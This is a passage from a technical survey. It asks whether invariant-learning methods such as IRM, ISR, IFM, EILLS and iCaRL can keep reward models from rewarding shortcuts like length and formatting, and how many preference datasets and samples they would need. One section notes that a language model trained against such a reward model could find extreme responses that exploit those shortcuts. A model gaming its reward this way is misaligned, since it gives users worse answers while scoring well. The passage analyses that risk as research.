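EILLS imposes enough conditions, but its objective is difficult to minimize. The guarantee applies only to the exact minimum, which Fan and colleagues find by searching through subsets of features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Thirty features give about a billion subsets, which is manageable, but the 4,000 internal features of a language model give more than $10^{1200}$.

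Gu and colleagues show that a general shortcut around this search is unlikely to exist. They prove that, even with two environments and no sampling error, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same non-zero best weights in both. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. They turn any 3SAT problem into a pair of environments in which each solution corresponds to one invariant set. A fast method for finding invariant sets would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SAT and every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, though nobody has proved that it isn't.

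The problem remains NP-hard even when the identification condition holds and every non-invariant set gives clearly different predictions in the two environments, so the difficulty does not come from too little variation. Approximate answers are also hard to find, since Gu and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee a reasonable prediction error for invariant prediction unless P = NP. In ordinary feature selection, by contrast, fast methods often predict well even when they choose some wrong features.

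These are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular collection of preference datasets is hard. Gu and colleagues also propose an estimator that needs less computation. It adds a penalty on each feature's weight to the pooled loss, and the penalty is larger if including that feature makes the best predictions vary more between environments. One setting controls how much computation goes into measuring this variation. When that setting is low, the method recovers the invariant features only if the relations among the features are simple enough in structure. A moderate penalty gives a compromise between the pooled and invariant solutions, which may be more useful when new data resemble the old.

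### Using variances as well as means

Another group of methods avoids the search and the need for named features by assuming more about the data. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the Gaussian model from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* and proposes two algorithms, both called ISR.

The first, ISR-Mean, averages the inputs of the pairs with $y=+1$ in each source. The invariant features have the same average everywhere, so these averages differ only along the shortcut directions. ISR-Mean finds those directions by applying principal component analysis to the averages, discards them, and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. It needs $d_e+1$ sources, the same threshold as IRM, but involves no difficult optimization and no condition on the variances. In the earlier two-source example with unequal variances,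 ISR-Mean would remove the shortcut that IRM could keep, because only the shortcut's mean changes.

ISR-Cov compares variances and correlations instead. It computes the covariance matrix of the inputs among pairs with $y=+1$ in two sources and subtracts one from the other:

$$\Delta\Sigma = (\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top .$$

Here $B$ describes how the shortcuts enter the model's inputs, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are their variances in the two sources. The invariant features cancel because their variance is the same in both. Only the shortcut directions remain, so two sources are enough to identify all of them. Suppose all five shortcuts have variance 1 in source P and 2 in source Q, while quality has variance 1 in both. ISR-Cov would then remove even jargon, whose mean never changes. If the variances were all 1, as in the original example, ISR-Cov could not identify any of the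 shortcuts.

Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with five invariant and five shortcut dimensions and 10,000 samples per environment. When the shortcut variances differed, ISR-Cov matched the best invariant predictor with two or more environments, while ISR-Mean needed six. They warn that sampling noise can hide the difference between variances that are close, and they suggest combining the results from several pairs of environments.

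ISR was also applied to the internal features of a trained language model. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut was the presence of words such as "never". ISR-Cov raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 66% to 74%, while average accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.3%. But the two environments were the sentences with and without such words, so someone had already identified the shortcut. A developer with several preference datasets would not know the shortcut in advance.

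In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) describe a similar two-environment subtraction but call it "extremely brittle" because it depends so heavily on the data model. Their main method, Iterative Feature Matching (IFM), needs more environments, but still far fewer than there are shortcuts. They allow the shortcuts to have any covariance matrix in each environment, as long as the matrix also includes an independent random part.

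IFM divides the environments into separate groups. In the first group, it finds the largest set of directions whose covariances, given the label, match in every environment, and discards the rest. It then repeats this on the next group with the remaining directions. A mixture of shortcuts might match by chance in one group, but the random parts of the covariances make it unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes at least about half of the remaining shortcut dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of $d_e$. With 32 shortcuts, this takes about five rounds of at least two environments each. The total of ten or more is far fewer than 33, but still more than a developer with three or four environments can supply.

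IRM does not benefit from the extra variation in covariance. Under the same assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that when there are no more environments than shortcuts, and the shortcut means are linearly independent, some mixture of shortcuts still satisfies the IRM constraint. They also ran an experiment with digit images, adding a row of noise pixels that was related to the digit and had a different covariance in each of 12 environments. With a three-layer network, IRM did no better than pooled training, and both reached 56% test accuracy. Matching covariances at the last layer gave 65%, and matching them at every layer gave 78%. A developer who wants to use fewer sources must therefore both find sources with the right differences and replace the IRM penalty.

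### Do reward-model features meet these assumptions?

ICP and EILLS need separate features, which the internal features of a reward model are not. Suppose one feature is quality plus length and another is quality minus length. If the length bias varies, neither has a stable relation to the label. Using both doesn't help, because the best weights then recover length and use it to predict the label. Only the empty subset passes, even though the average of the two features is exactly quality.

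EILLS is more plausible with a small set of interpretable features, such as those that Movva and colleagues extracted from preference datasets. The search would be computationally feasible, but a shortcut missing from the set could still influence the result through features correlated with it. And if annotators in every environment like lists to the same degree, lists are a real cause of the label, so a causal method would keep them whether or not the developer wants to reward them.

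ISR and IFM can handle mixed features, but they need quality to have the same distribution among winning responses in every source. IRM requires only that the same quality difference gives the same odds of winning. Suppose one dataset pairs two responses from the same language model, while another pairs a strong model with a weak one. Quality differences might have mean 0.5 and variance 1 in the first, and mean 1 and variance 2 in the second. The best weight on quality is 1 in both, which means annotators respond to quality in the same way, so IRM would keep quality as a feature. ISR-Cov would treat it as a shortcut because its variance changes. Since developers choose response pairs in different ways, such changes in distribution are probably common.

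Both methods also take as input the number of invariant dimensions, which nobody knows for a reward model. The assumption that shortcuts vary in spread is easier to accept, at least for length, and a developer can check it directly. But it also has to hold for shortcuts nobody has labelled.

| Result | Main assumption | Environments needed | Plausible for reward-model features? |
|---|---|---|---|
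| ICP | Named features; interventions leave the annotators' judgement unchanged | Depends on the interventions; two can be enough | No. It returns nothing for pairs in random order |
| EILLS | Named features; the best weights change for every set that includes a shortcut | Two can be enough | Perhaps for a short list of extracted features, but not for internal ones |
| Full IRM in the two-bit example | Two yes-or-no features, one of them with a constant relation to the label | Two | Too simple, and IRMv1 may still miss the answer |
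| ISR-Mean | Quality has the same mean among winners; no source's shortcut means are a weighted mix of the others' | $d_e+1$ | Doubtful, because quality gaps depend on how developers pair responses |
| ISR-Cov | Quality has the same covariance among winners; the shortcuts' variance differs | Two | Doubtful for quality, more plausible for length |
| IFM | As for ISR-Cov, with an independent random part in each source's shortcut covariance | On the order of $\log d_e$ | Doubtful, especially for sources built with the same language models |

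## Does the count still hold for a large neural reward model?

A linear model that gives length no weight on its training pairs gives it no weight anywhere else. The linear theorems depend on this, because it lets each source rule out mixtures of shortcuts for all responses. A neural network can ignore length in responses like those it was trained on and reward it in others, so a source may rule out a shortcut only for the kind of response it contains. Arjovsky and colleagues considered assuming that each environment still removes one degree of freedom from a non-linear model. They could not state a "nonlinear general position" condition and prove that almost all environments meet it, and they left the problem open.

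### A model that is invariant only near its training data

Theorem 6.1 of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that uses this freedom. The features are Gaussian, as in the linear case, but the model's input can be any function of them from which they can be recovered. In the simplified version, every shortcut has variance 1.

The pairs in a source cluster around its shortcut mean $\mu_e$ when the first response wins and around $-\mu_e$ when the second wins. With $d_e$ shortcuts, a typical pair is about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its centre. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around every centre, for some $\epsilon>1$. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it also uses the shortcuts, with the weights that pooled training would give. The share of training pairs outside the balls is at most

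$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

and the invariance penalty is roughly proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$, so it shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows. This penalty checks every weight of the final classifier, which makes it stricter than IRMv1.

The table gives this bound for $\epsilon=2$, along with the exact share of Gaussian pairs that fall outside their own ball.

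| Shortcuts | Bound | Exact share | Pairs outside, of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 7.5% | 3,000 |
| 20 | 8.2% | 0.5% | 200 |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.003% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.0004% | 0.000001% | 0.0005 |

With 100 shortcuts, a training set of this size would almost certainly contain no pair on which this predictor differs from the truly invariant one, so the two would have the same loss and penalty for any $\lambda$. With 20 shortcuts, they differ on a few pairs, but the constructed predictor has the lower loss on those pairs, which can outweigh its small penalty.

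The difference matters on new data. If a new source's mean is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every centre, the predictor matches pooled training on all but a share $q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}e^{-\delta^2}$ of the new pairs. That share is 4% with four training sources and $\delta=2$, and 8% with eight sources and the same $\delta$. If the shortcuts' relation to the label is also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error rate exceeds 97.5% minus $q$.

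The theorem is less worrying for ordinary preference datasets. With $\epsilon=2$ and many shortcuts, a new source's pairs fall mostly outside the balls only if its shortcut means differ from those of every training source by more than about one standard deviation per shortcut. If annotators in a new dataset judged the same pairs but preferred shorter responses, the pairs would still lie inside the balls, where the predictor ignores length. The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists and that the objective cannot rule it out. Gradient descent might find a simpler model that ignores length everywhere, but not because of the invariance penalty.

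The risk is greater when a developer trains a language model against the reward model. Because a reward model scores each response separately, the equivalent failure would be a score that doesn't depend on length and formatting in ordinary responses but increases with them in extreme ones. Training the language model is effectively a search for high-scoring responses, so it could produce those extreme responses.

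### What it would take to cover the space

Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the guarantee holds again if the training environments "cover" the space of possible environments, but pooled training should then work just as well. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) gives one precise version of coverage. It assumes that hidden features cause the outcome and that the model's inputs are an unknown function of those features. If the environments include interventions that set the hidden features to every possible combination of values, only the correct predictor minimizes the worst-case squared error. A reward model needs only this predictor, so it doesn't matter that the hidden features remain unidentified.

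For text, coverage would mean that good and bad responses both occur with every combination of length, formatting and tone that the reward model will later have to score. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and each might need to occur across many topics. One dataset can contain many combinations, so the number of datasets needed can be smaller than the number of combinations. But in the geometry of Theorem 6.1, the number of sources grows exponentially with the number of shortcuts, $d_e$. If the possible shortcut means fill a region twice as wide as the ball around one centre, covering it takes at least $2^{d_e-1}$ sources, which is 16 for five shortcuts and more than half a million for 20.

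### Non-linear results that do give a number

Invariant learning can handle non-linear prediction when the features are already identified. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extends the two-environment result for EILLS to neural networks that select from a list of measured features. Its method, FAIR, trains a second network for each environment to predict the first network's errors from the features the first network selected, and the objective penalizes any success. The condition on the environments is much the same as for EILLS, except that it compares expected labels instead of best weights.

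FAIR would also reject the predictor from Theorem 6.1. Once that predictor uses length for unusual responses, length is one of its selected features, so the second network can use it to predict the errors on familiar responses too. This works because FAIR, like EILLS, keeps or drops whole features, which is impossible when a network learns its own features.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addresses learned features with a method called iCaRL. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs data from a few hidden variables, first recovers the hidden features from the inputs, labels and environments. Statistical tests then find which features cause the label. These tests rely on two causes of the same outcome becoming more dependent once the outcome is known. A final model predicts the label from those causes alone.

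The recovery step requires the hidden features to follow an exponential-family distribution given the label and the environment. Each feature $x$ needs at least two statistics, such as $x$ and $x^2$, and the label and environment set a parameter for each statistic. The function from hidden features to inputs must be smooth and map different feature values to different inputs. With $k$ statistics in total, the theorem requires $k+1$ combinations of label and environment. Subtracting the parameters of one combination from those of the other $k$ must give an invertible $k\times k$ matrix.

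This implies a minimum number of sources for preference data. With $n$ hidden features, $k$ is at least $2n$. The label has two values, so $E$ sources supply $2E$ combinations, and reaching $2n+1$ combinations takes at least $n+1$ sources. One virtue and five shortcuts would need at least seven sources, compared with six in the linear theorem. If the hidden features depend on one another, the minimum can be higher.

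The matrix condition also requires quality to vary across sources. For Gaussian features, the parameter for $x^2$ depends only on the variance. Swapping the two responses reverses the label but leaves the variance unchanged, so only a difference between sources can change this parameter. If quality has the same variance in every source, the matrix has a row of zeros and is not invertible. Differences in how developers pair responses could therefore help iCaRL, whereas ISR-Cov and IFM require quality not to vary across sources.

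Lu and colleagues tested iCaRL on a regression problem with two hidden features and two training environments. In a new environment with a much noisier shortcut, the mean squared error was 28 for iCaRL, 150 for IRM and 221 for pooled training. A numerical outcome takes many values, so two environments could provide enough combinations of outcome and environment. Another test used coloured images of clothing, with a yes-or-no label and ten hidden features in the model. Its two environments provided only four combinations, while the theorem requires at least 21. iCaRL still reached 73.6% accuracy, close to the achievable 75%, so the condition is not always necessary in practice.

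Recovering hidden features without using a label takes more environments. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) assumes at least $2n+m+1$, where $n$ is the number of hidden features and $m$ is the number of pairs that remain dependent given all the other features. For six features, this ranges from 13 if no pairs are dependent to 28 if all 15 are. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) requires only about $\log n$ environments, but the inputs must be a linear function of the hidden features. For any two features, there must also be one environment that holds the first constant but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Ordinary preference datasets are unlikely to have this design.

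*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves that the exact form of IRM can work with any continuous representation. The main condition is that every representation invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all possible environments. The paper does not determine how many training environments this condition requires in its general setting. The result is compatible with Theorem 6.1, whose predictor is only approximately invariant.

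### When a model fits every training pair

A language model with billions of parameters can fit tens of thousands of preference pairs perfectly, including those annotators mislabelled. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that a perfect fit alone can make invariance unattainable.

They study a linear classifier with two environments, one invariant direction and one shortcut direction. The data have many more dimensions than examples, so each example also has a lot of its own noise. The shortcut's strength $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and lower in the second. In some such settings, a two-stage method finds an almost invariant classifier with at least 99% probability. But with the same probability, any method that fits all the training data with a positive margin produces a classifier with an error rate of at least 50% for some $\theta$ between −1 and 1.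 Invariant classifiers that fit the data perfectly exist in these settings, but no method can reliably find them from the sample.

Suppose the shortcut's strength is 1 in source 1 and 0.5 in source 2. The winner-minus-loser features then average to quality plus the shortcut in source 1, and to quality plus half the shortcut in source 2. To cancel the shortcut, a classifier must take twice the second average and subtract the first, so the pairs in source 1 must count negatively. But in high dimensions, a classifier can fit a pair's individual noise only by adding that pair's own features to its weights. Fitting every pair therefore makes the pairs in both sources count positively, and the shortcut remains.

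The IRMv1 penalty also becomes very weak. It squares the average of $m\,\sigma(-m)$ in each source, which is tiny for any pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin. If every margin is 10, the squared average is about $2\times10^{-7}$, whichever features produced the margins. Even with a $\lambda$ of 100,000, the penalty adds only about 0.02 per source to the objective, and wider margins reduce that further.

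Wald and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, IRMv1 and four other invariance methods outperformed pooled training when the shortcut changed. Beyond about 100 dimensions, they began to fit the training data perfectly, and IRMv1 eventually performed almost the same as pooled training. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes Bayesian IRM, which accounts for uncertainty about the classifier, as a response to overfitting on insufficient data. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) instead extrapolates the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training environments to imitate more diverse environments.

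Whether a reward model reaches this point depends on how long the developer trains it. Many developers make only one pass over the data, which usually leaves many pairs misranked. A developer can check by measuring training accuracy. If careful annotators would agree with only 70% of the labels, a model that fits nearly all of them has memorized individual pairs.

The two-stage method avoids the problem by using separate data for the invariance constraint. It trains one classifier per environment on half the data, then uses the other half to choose how to combine their scores. The second stage has only one weight per environment, so it has little room to overfit. However, the method does not make up for missing sources. In the earlier example with sources P, Q, R and S and five shortcuts, the four sources' biases are linearly independent, so the only combination of their scores that cancels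 every shortcut gives each score zero weight.

### How many shortcuts could a reward model have?

A reward model's score is usually a linear function of the features in its last layer. If that layer has 4,000 features, the shortcuts can take up at most 4,000 independent directions, so $d_e$ is at most 4,000 and the linear theorem would require at most 4,001 sources. Counting the surface features already known to influence reward models gives a lower bound. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five. If these vary independently, $d_e$ is at least five and the linear theorem requires at least six sources.

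Three or four sources are fewer than even the lower bound. A better estimate would still show how many more sources to collect. It would also indicate whether Theorem 6.1 is a practical concern, because its predictor is much easier to detect with five shortcuts than with 50.

A developer could lower the upper bound by subtracting the rejected response's last-layer features from the preferred response's in each pair, then counting the principal components that explain most of the variation in these differences. Real responses probably vary along far fewer than 4,000 directions. But this count would include directions that reflect quality, and it might miss a shortcut that varies little but strongly affects the score.

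A developer could raise the lower bound by rewriting responses to change one surface feature at a time and recording how the last-layer features shift. The number of independent shifts counts only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test.

To match the theorem's $d_e$ most closely, the developer would divide the pairs into many groups, for example by topic or by the language model that wrote the responses. They would then average the winner-minus-loser features in each group and count the principal components of those averages with more variance than random groups produce. Forty groups could reveal up to 39 dimensions. With 1,000 pairs per group, each average would have a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so the method would miss small differences between groups. It would also miss any shortcut with the same bias in every group, and it would count quality as a dimension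 if the average quality gap between winners and losers varied between groups.

### Training only the final layer

The linear theory fits best when the developer freezes the language model and trains only a linear layer on top. The margin is then a linear function of the difference between the two responses' features. The layer has the same weights in every region, so it cannot represent the predictor from Theorem 6.1 on its own.

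The frozen features can still be non-linear. A language model might have one feature that tracks length and another that is active only for very long responses. The linear layer could give the first zero weight and the second a positive weight. The two features count as separate shortcuts, so non-linearity raises $d_e$, which raises the number of sources required.

Freezing also limits overfitting. A linear classifier can typically fit random labels perfectly only if there are fewer than about two examples per feature. With 4,000 features, that is about 8,000 pairs, so a linear layer is unlikely to fit 40,000 noisy pairs perfectly, though it could fit a small dataset. Wald and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random features from a frozen image network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. They added a penalty meant to equalize one type of error between land and water backgrounds,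 but it stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit all the training images. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

The main drawback of freezing is that the linear layer can use only distinctions the language model already represents. If the model's features do not separate quality from length, no choice of weights will. Full fine-tuning can learn new features, but the linear guarantee no longer applies, and the width of the last layer no longer limits the number of shortcuts. A single last-layer feature could then combine many shortcuts in different ways for different responses.

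As a compromise, a developer could fine-tune the model on part of the data, freeze it, and train a new final layer with the invariance penalty on the remaining pairs. The linear count would then apply to that last step. But fine-tuning on pooled data may already have merged quality with the shortcuts, in which case the new layer could not separate them.

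## How different must the environments be for the penalty to act?

In the linear theorems, a slight difference between sources counts as much as a large one. In training, the difference has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the loss term and to stand out from sampling noise. Both conditions can be worked out by hand for a single yes-or-no shortcut.

### The penalty for one shortcut

Suppose every pair has a longer and a shorter response, and the reward model scores only length, giving the longer response $w$ points more. In source $e$, the longer response wins a share $p_e$ of the pairs. The margin $m$ is $w$ in those pairs and $-w$ in the rest. The IRMv1 gradient is the average of $-m\,\sigma(-m)$, as before, and since $\sigma(-w)=1-\sigma(w)$, it simplifies to

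$$g_e = -p_e\,w\,\sigma(-w) + (1-p_e)\,w\,\sigma(w) = w\big(\sigma(w)-p_e\big).$$

The model predicts that the longer response wins with probability $\sigma(w)$, so the gradient is the length weight times the model's error about that source. Pooled training on sources of equal size sets $\sigma(w)$ to the average rate $\bar p$. The average penalty at that point is therefore

$$\frac1E\sum_e w^2(\bar p-p_e)^2 = w^2V,$$

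where $V$ is the variance of the rates across sources. The table works this out for some invented sets of rates.

| Longer-wins rates | Pooled weight $w$ | Variance $V$ | Mean penalty $w^2V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62%, 62%, 62% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 62%, 64% | 0.49 | 0.00027 | 0.000064 |
| 57%, 62%, 67% | 0.49 | 0.0017 | 0.00040 |
| 80%, 90% | 1.73 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

When the rates are equal, the pooled model has zero penalty, so IRM treats length as an invariant feature and returns the pooled model for any $\lambda$.

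The rates in the last row come from the coloured-digit images that Arjovsky and colleagues used to demonstrate IRM, where colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. These rates give a penalty about 118 times as large as rates of 60%, 62% and 64% do. The variance is 9.4 times as large, and $w^2$ is 12.6 times as large because a stronger shortcut gets a larger weight. A mild bias that barely varies between sources therefore produces a very weak signal.

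A shortcut can be harmful even when its signal in training is weak. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* includes a theorem that the penalty can be small in every training environment and still be large in a test environment. If the model in the second row were tested on a new source where longer responses won 40% of the time, its squared gradient there would be 0.0116, about 180 times its average in training.

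### Why a larger λ may leave the shortcut in place

A small penalty might seem easy to fix by raising $\lambda$. But away from the pooled weight, the mean penalty is

$$P(w) = w^2\Big[\big(\sigma(w)-\bar p\big)^2 + V\Big].$$

The penalty is zero at $w=0$, where the model ignores length, and has a second local minimum just below the pooled weight. For the sources at 60%, 62% and 64%, the penalty is 0.000064 at the pooled weight of 0.49. If $w$ falls to 0.25, the penalty rises to 0.00023 because the model is underconfident in all three sources. Gradient descent that starts from the pooled model would therefore have to increase the penalty before reaching $w=0$.

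Raising $\lambda$ does not remove the hump. The loss is lowest at $w=0.490$, and the penalty's second minimum is at $w=0.479$. Between these weights the loss pushes $w$ up and the penalty pushes it down, so the full objective has a local minimum there for every positive $\lambda$. Even a very large $\lambda$ could therefore leave the length weight only 2% below its pooled value. The model that ignores length has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 460, but gradient descent may never reach it.

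The second minimum disappears if the sources differ enough. If three evenly spaced rates average 62%, they must span a range slightly wider than 57% to 67%. If two sources average 85%, their rates must differ by about 21 percentage points. The two sources of coloured digits differ by less than that, so a model that saw only the digits' colour would get stuck as well.

Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the IRMv1 objective is non-convex and sensitive to where training starts. Kamath and colleagues found that ordinary optimizers sometimes stopped at local minima even in their two-feature examples, so they listed all the candidate solutions and compared them directly.

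### What an invariant quality feature changes

A model that sees only length has nothing to replace it with. Suppose the model can also score correctness, and the correct response wins 65% of the time in every source, independently of length. Kamath and colleagues use the fact that, for any model of two such features, the gradient in a source is a straight-line function of $p_e$. The mean penalty can therefore always be written as

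$$\bar g^2 + k^2V.$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient across the sources and $k$ is the rate at which the gradient changes with $p_e$. With length alone, $k$ has the same size as $w$. With correctness included, the pooled model's $k$ is 0.41 instead of 0.49, and its penalty falls from 0.000064 to 0.000044. The signal from length is about a third weaker because the model's confidence no longer depends on length alone.

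The model can now also avoid the hump. As it lowers the length weight, it can raise the correctness weight to keep its average confidence right. Along this path $\bar g$ stays at zero and $k$ shrinks steadily, so the penalty falls all the way to the model that scores only correctness. The table shows where the objective is lowest for sources at 60%, 62% and 64%, assuming unlimited data.

| $\lambda$ | Length weight | Correctness weight |
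|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 600 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

The length weight falls gradually as $\lambda$ rises, and halving it takes a $\lambda$ of roughly $0.16/V$. That is about 16 for datasets A and B in the earlier example, where longer responses won 60% and 80% of the time, but 600 for these three sources. A developer who copied a $\lambda$ of 100 from a project with more varied data would remove only about an eighth of the length weight.

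This route depends on the model learning to recognize correctness before the penalty becomes strong. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves, for the networks it analyzes, that a heavy IRMv1 penalty applied from the start prevents the model from learning any features, however many environments there are. After enough pooled training, the same penalty strengthens the invariant features and suppresses the spurious ones. The table shows the same pattern up to a $\lambda$ of 600. Kamath and colleagues accordingly kept $\lambda$ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps of their experiments, then raised it to a random value between 100 and a million.

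Choosing this schedule is difficult. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) describes the penalty as often too weak to enforce invariance or so strong that the model cannot learn all the useful patterns, and notes that tuning $\lambda$ and the length of pretraining takes significant effort. The starting point can matter even with very few features. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) analyzes a regression problem with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments, in which four solutions satisfy the IRMv1 constraint: the right one, the model that always outputs zero, and two that use the spurious feature. Gradient descent ended at different solutions depending on where it began, while the paper's alternative method, MRI-v1, always reached the right one. The two spurious solutions would not arise in the preference example, because the correct response there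 wins far less than 92% of the time, the threshold given earlier.

### How sampling noise compares with the signal

So far the rates have been exact. In practice a developer estimates each gradient from a sample of $n$ pairs, and the obvious method, called a plug-in estimate, is to square the sample average $\hat g_e$. Its expected value is too high:

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat g_e^2\big] = g_e^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{n}.$$

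With length as the only feature, the gradient from one pair has variance $w^2p_e(1-p_e)$. The weight cancels when the noise term is divided by the signal $w^2V$, so the two are equal when

$$n = \frac{\text{average of } p_e(1-p_e)}{V}.$$

For sources at 60%, 62% and 64%, the noise term equals the signal at $0.2353/0.000267$, or about 880 pairs per source. In a batch of 64 pairs per source, the noise term is about 14 times the signal. For sources at 80% and 90%, the two are equal at 50 pairs per source, so a batch of 64 pairs per source contains more signal than noise.

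Adding correctness increases the noise relative to the signal, because it adds variation to each pair's gradient and weakens the signal from length. The noise term then equals the signal at about 2,800 pairs per source, and is 44 times the signal in a batch of 64.

Minimizing the noise term also shrinks the weights on both correctness and length, because the term grows with the size of all the margins, whatever produced them. With batches of 64 and a $\lambda$ of 10,000, both weights would fall below 0.001, but the length weight would still be 72% as large as the correctness weight, compared with 79% after pooled training. The model would give all responses nearly the same score and still rank them much as the pooled model does.

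A developer could therefore get a result close to pooled training whether $\lambda$ is small or large. A small $\lambda$ barely changes the weights, and a large one applied to noisy estimates shrinks all the weights without changing their proportions much.

### What the two-batch estimate fixes

Arjovsky and colleagues remove the noise term by multiplying the average gradients of two independent batches from the same source, instead of squaring the average from one batch. The errors in the two batches are unrelated, so they cancel on average and the expected product is exactly $g_e^2$. The penalty no longer shrinks every weight just because the batches are small.

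The individual estimates remain very noisy. In the example with correctness, two batches of 64 pairs from each of the three sources give an estimate with a standard deviation 26 times the signal, so the estimated penalty would be negative in nearly half of the training steps. Averaging over about 680 steps, or 87,000 pairs per source, would reduce the error to the size of the signal.

The two-batch method also corrects only for the error from sampling batches from a dataset. If the developer reuses the same pairs over several passes, the estimate converges to the squared gradient on that dataset, which includes the chance error in its rates. With about 850 pairs per source, chance alone makes the win rate of correct responses vary between sources as much as the true longer-wins rates do. A large $\lambda$ would then penalize correctness about as strongly as length. Fresh pairs avoid this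 problem if the developer has enough of them.

Nor does the method strengthen the signal itself, which stays at zero for the pooled model if the true rates are equal.

### How many samples the theory requires

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives formal bounds on the number of samples. Consider a finite list of candidate models $\mathcal H$, and accept those whose penalty is at most some threshold. Let $\kappa$ be the distance from the threshold to the nearest candidate's true penalty, and let $L'$ be the largest gradient that a single pair can produce. The estimated penalties then sort every candidate correctly, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the total number of samples exceeds

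$$\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta}.$$

A second requirement ensures that the chosen model's loss is close to the lowest among the accepted models. It has the same form as the usual bound for pooled training.

In the example with only length, suppose the candidates are the pooled model and one that ignores length, with a threshold halfway between their penalties. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 27 million pairs for rates of 80% and 90%, and 675 million for rates of 60%, 62% and 64%. Halving the gaps between the rates divides the penalty by four and multiplies the bound by 16.

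These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and much of their size comes from the proof technique. The paper's estimator matches each sample with only one other from the same environment and multiplies their gradients. This keeps the penalty a simple average, to which standard inequalities apply, but it discards most of the information. For the three similar sources, the estimator's standard error falls below the signal only at about 520,000 pairs per source. Multiplying the gradients for every combination of two pairs within a source would reach the same precision with about 1,500 pairs per source.

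For linear regression, the paper also proves that the squared distance between the estimated weights and the correct invariant ones is at most $\epsilon$ once the number of samples exceeds a multiple of $1/\epsilon^2$. Pooled training stays biased in this setting even with unlimited data. But the proof assumes a stronger form of the general-position condition, which requires a minimum amount of variation between environments. If the environments are too similar to meet it, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of samples.

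The paper's experiments suggest that breaking even with the noise is far from enough. On coloured digits with the same 80% and 90% rates in training, the error rates in a test environment with the colours reversed were:

| Training samples in total | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% | 77% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 60% |
| 60,000 | 72% | 33% |

When shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, as in this experiment, the signal equals the plug-in noise at about 90 samples per environment. IRM had no clear advantage at 2,500 samples per environment and gained one only at 5,000, so it needed roughly 30 to 50 times the break-even number. At the same multiple, each of the three preference sources would need about 75,000 to 150,000 pairs. This is a rough guess, because the network had to learn digit shapes from scratch, while a reward model starts from a trained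 language model and may need less data.

### Testing whether shortcut coefficients differ

A developer can estimate the signal before training with the penalty. The simplest way is to compare how often the longer response wins in each source, but these rates can differ even when annotators treat length the same way. If longer responses are more often correct in one source than in another, they will win more often there even though annotators everywhere judge a given pair alike. IRM then has nothing to correct. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* shows that when the expected label given all the features is the same in every environment, IRM and pooled training converge to the same model and need similar amounts of data.

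The test should therefore compare the effect of length across sources after accounting for quality. The developer fits a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the differences in length, formatting and other named shortcuts, along with a measure of quality, such as correctness on questions with known answers. The developer fits it twice, first with the same shortcut coefficients in every source and then with shortcut coefficients that vary by source. A likelihood-ratio test then shows whether the second version improves the fit by more than chance would explain. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so the developer should resample whole prompts to check the result.

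If length is the only feature, rates of 60%, 62% and 64% correspond to coefficients of 0.41, 0.49 and 0.58. Detecting a difference among these three rates with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 2,800 pairs per source, compared with 200 for rates of 80% and 90%.

In a large dataset even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the developer also needs to know how large the difference is. Subtracting the variance expected from sampling error from the observed variance gives an estimate of $V$, and $0.16/V$ is roughly the $\lambda$ needed to halve the length weight. The coefficient on quality needs the same test, because if it varies as much as the coefficient on length, the penalty will act against both.

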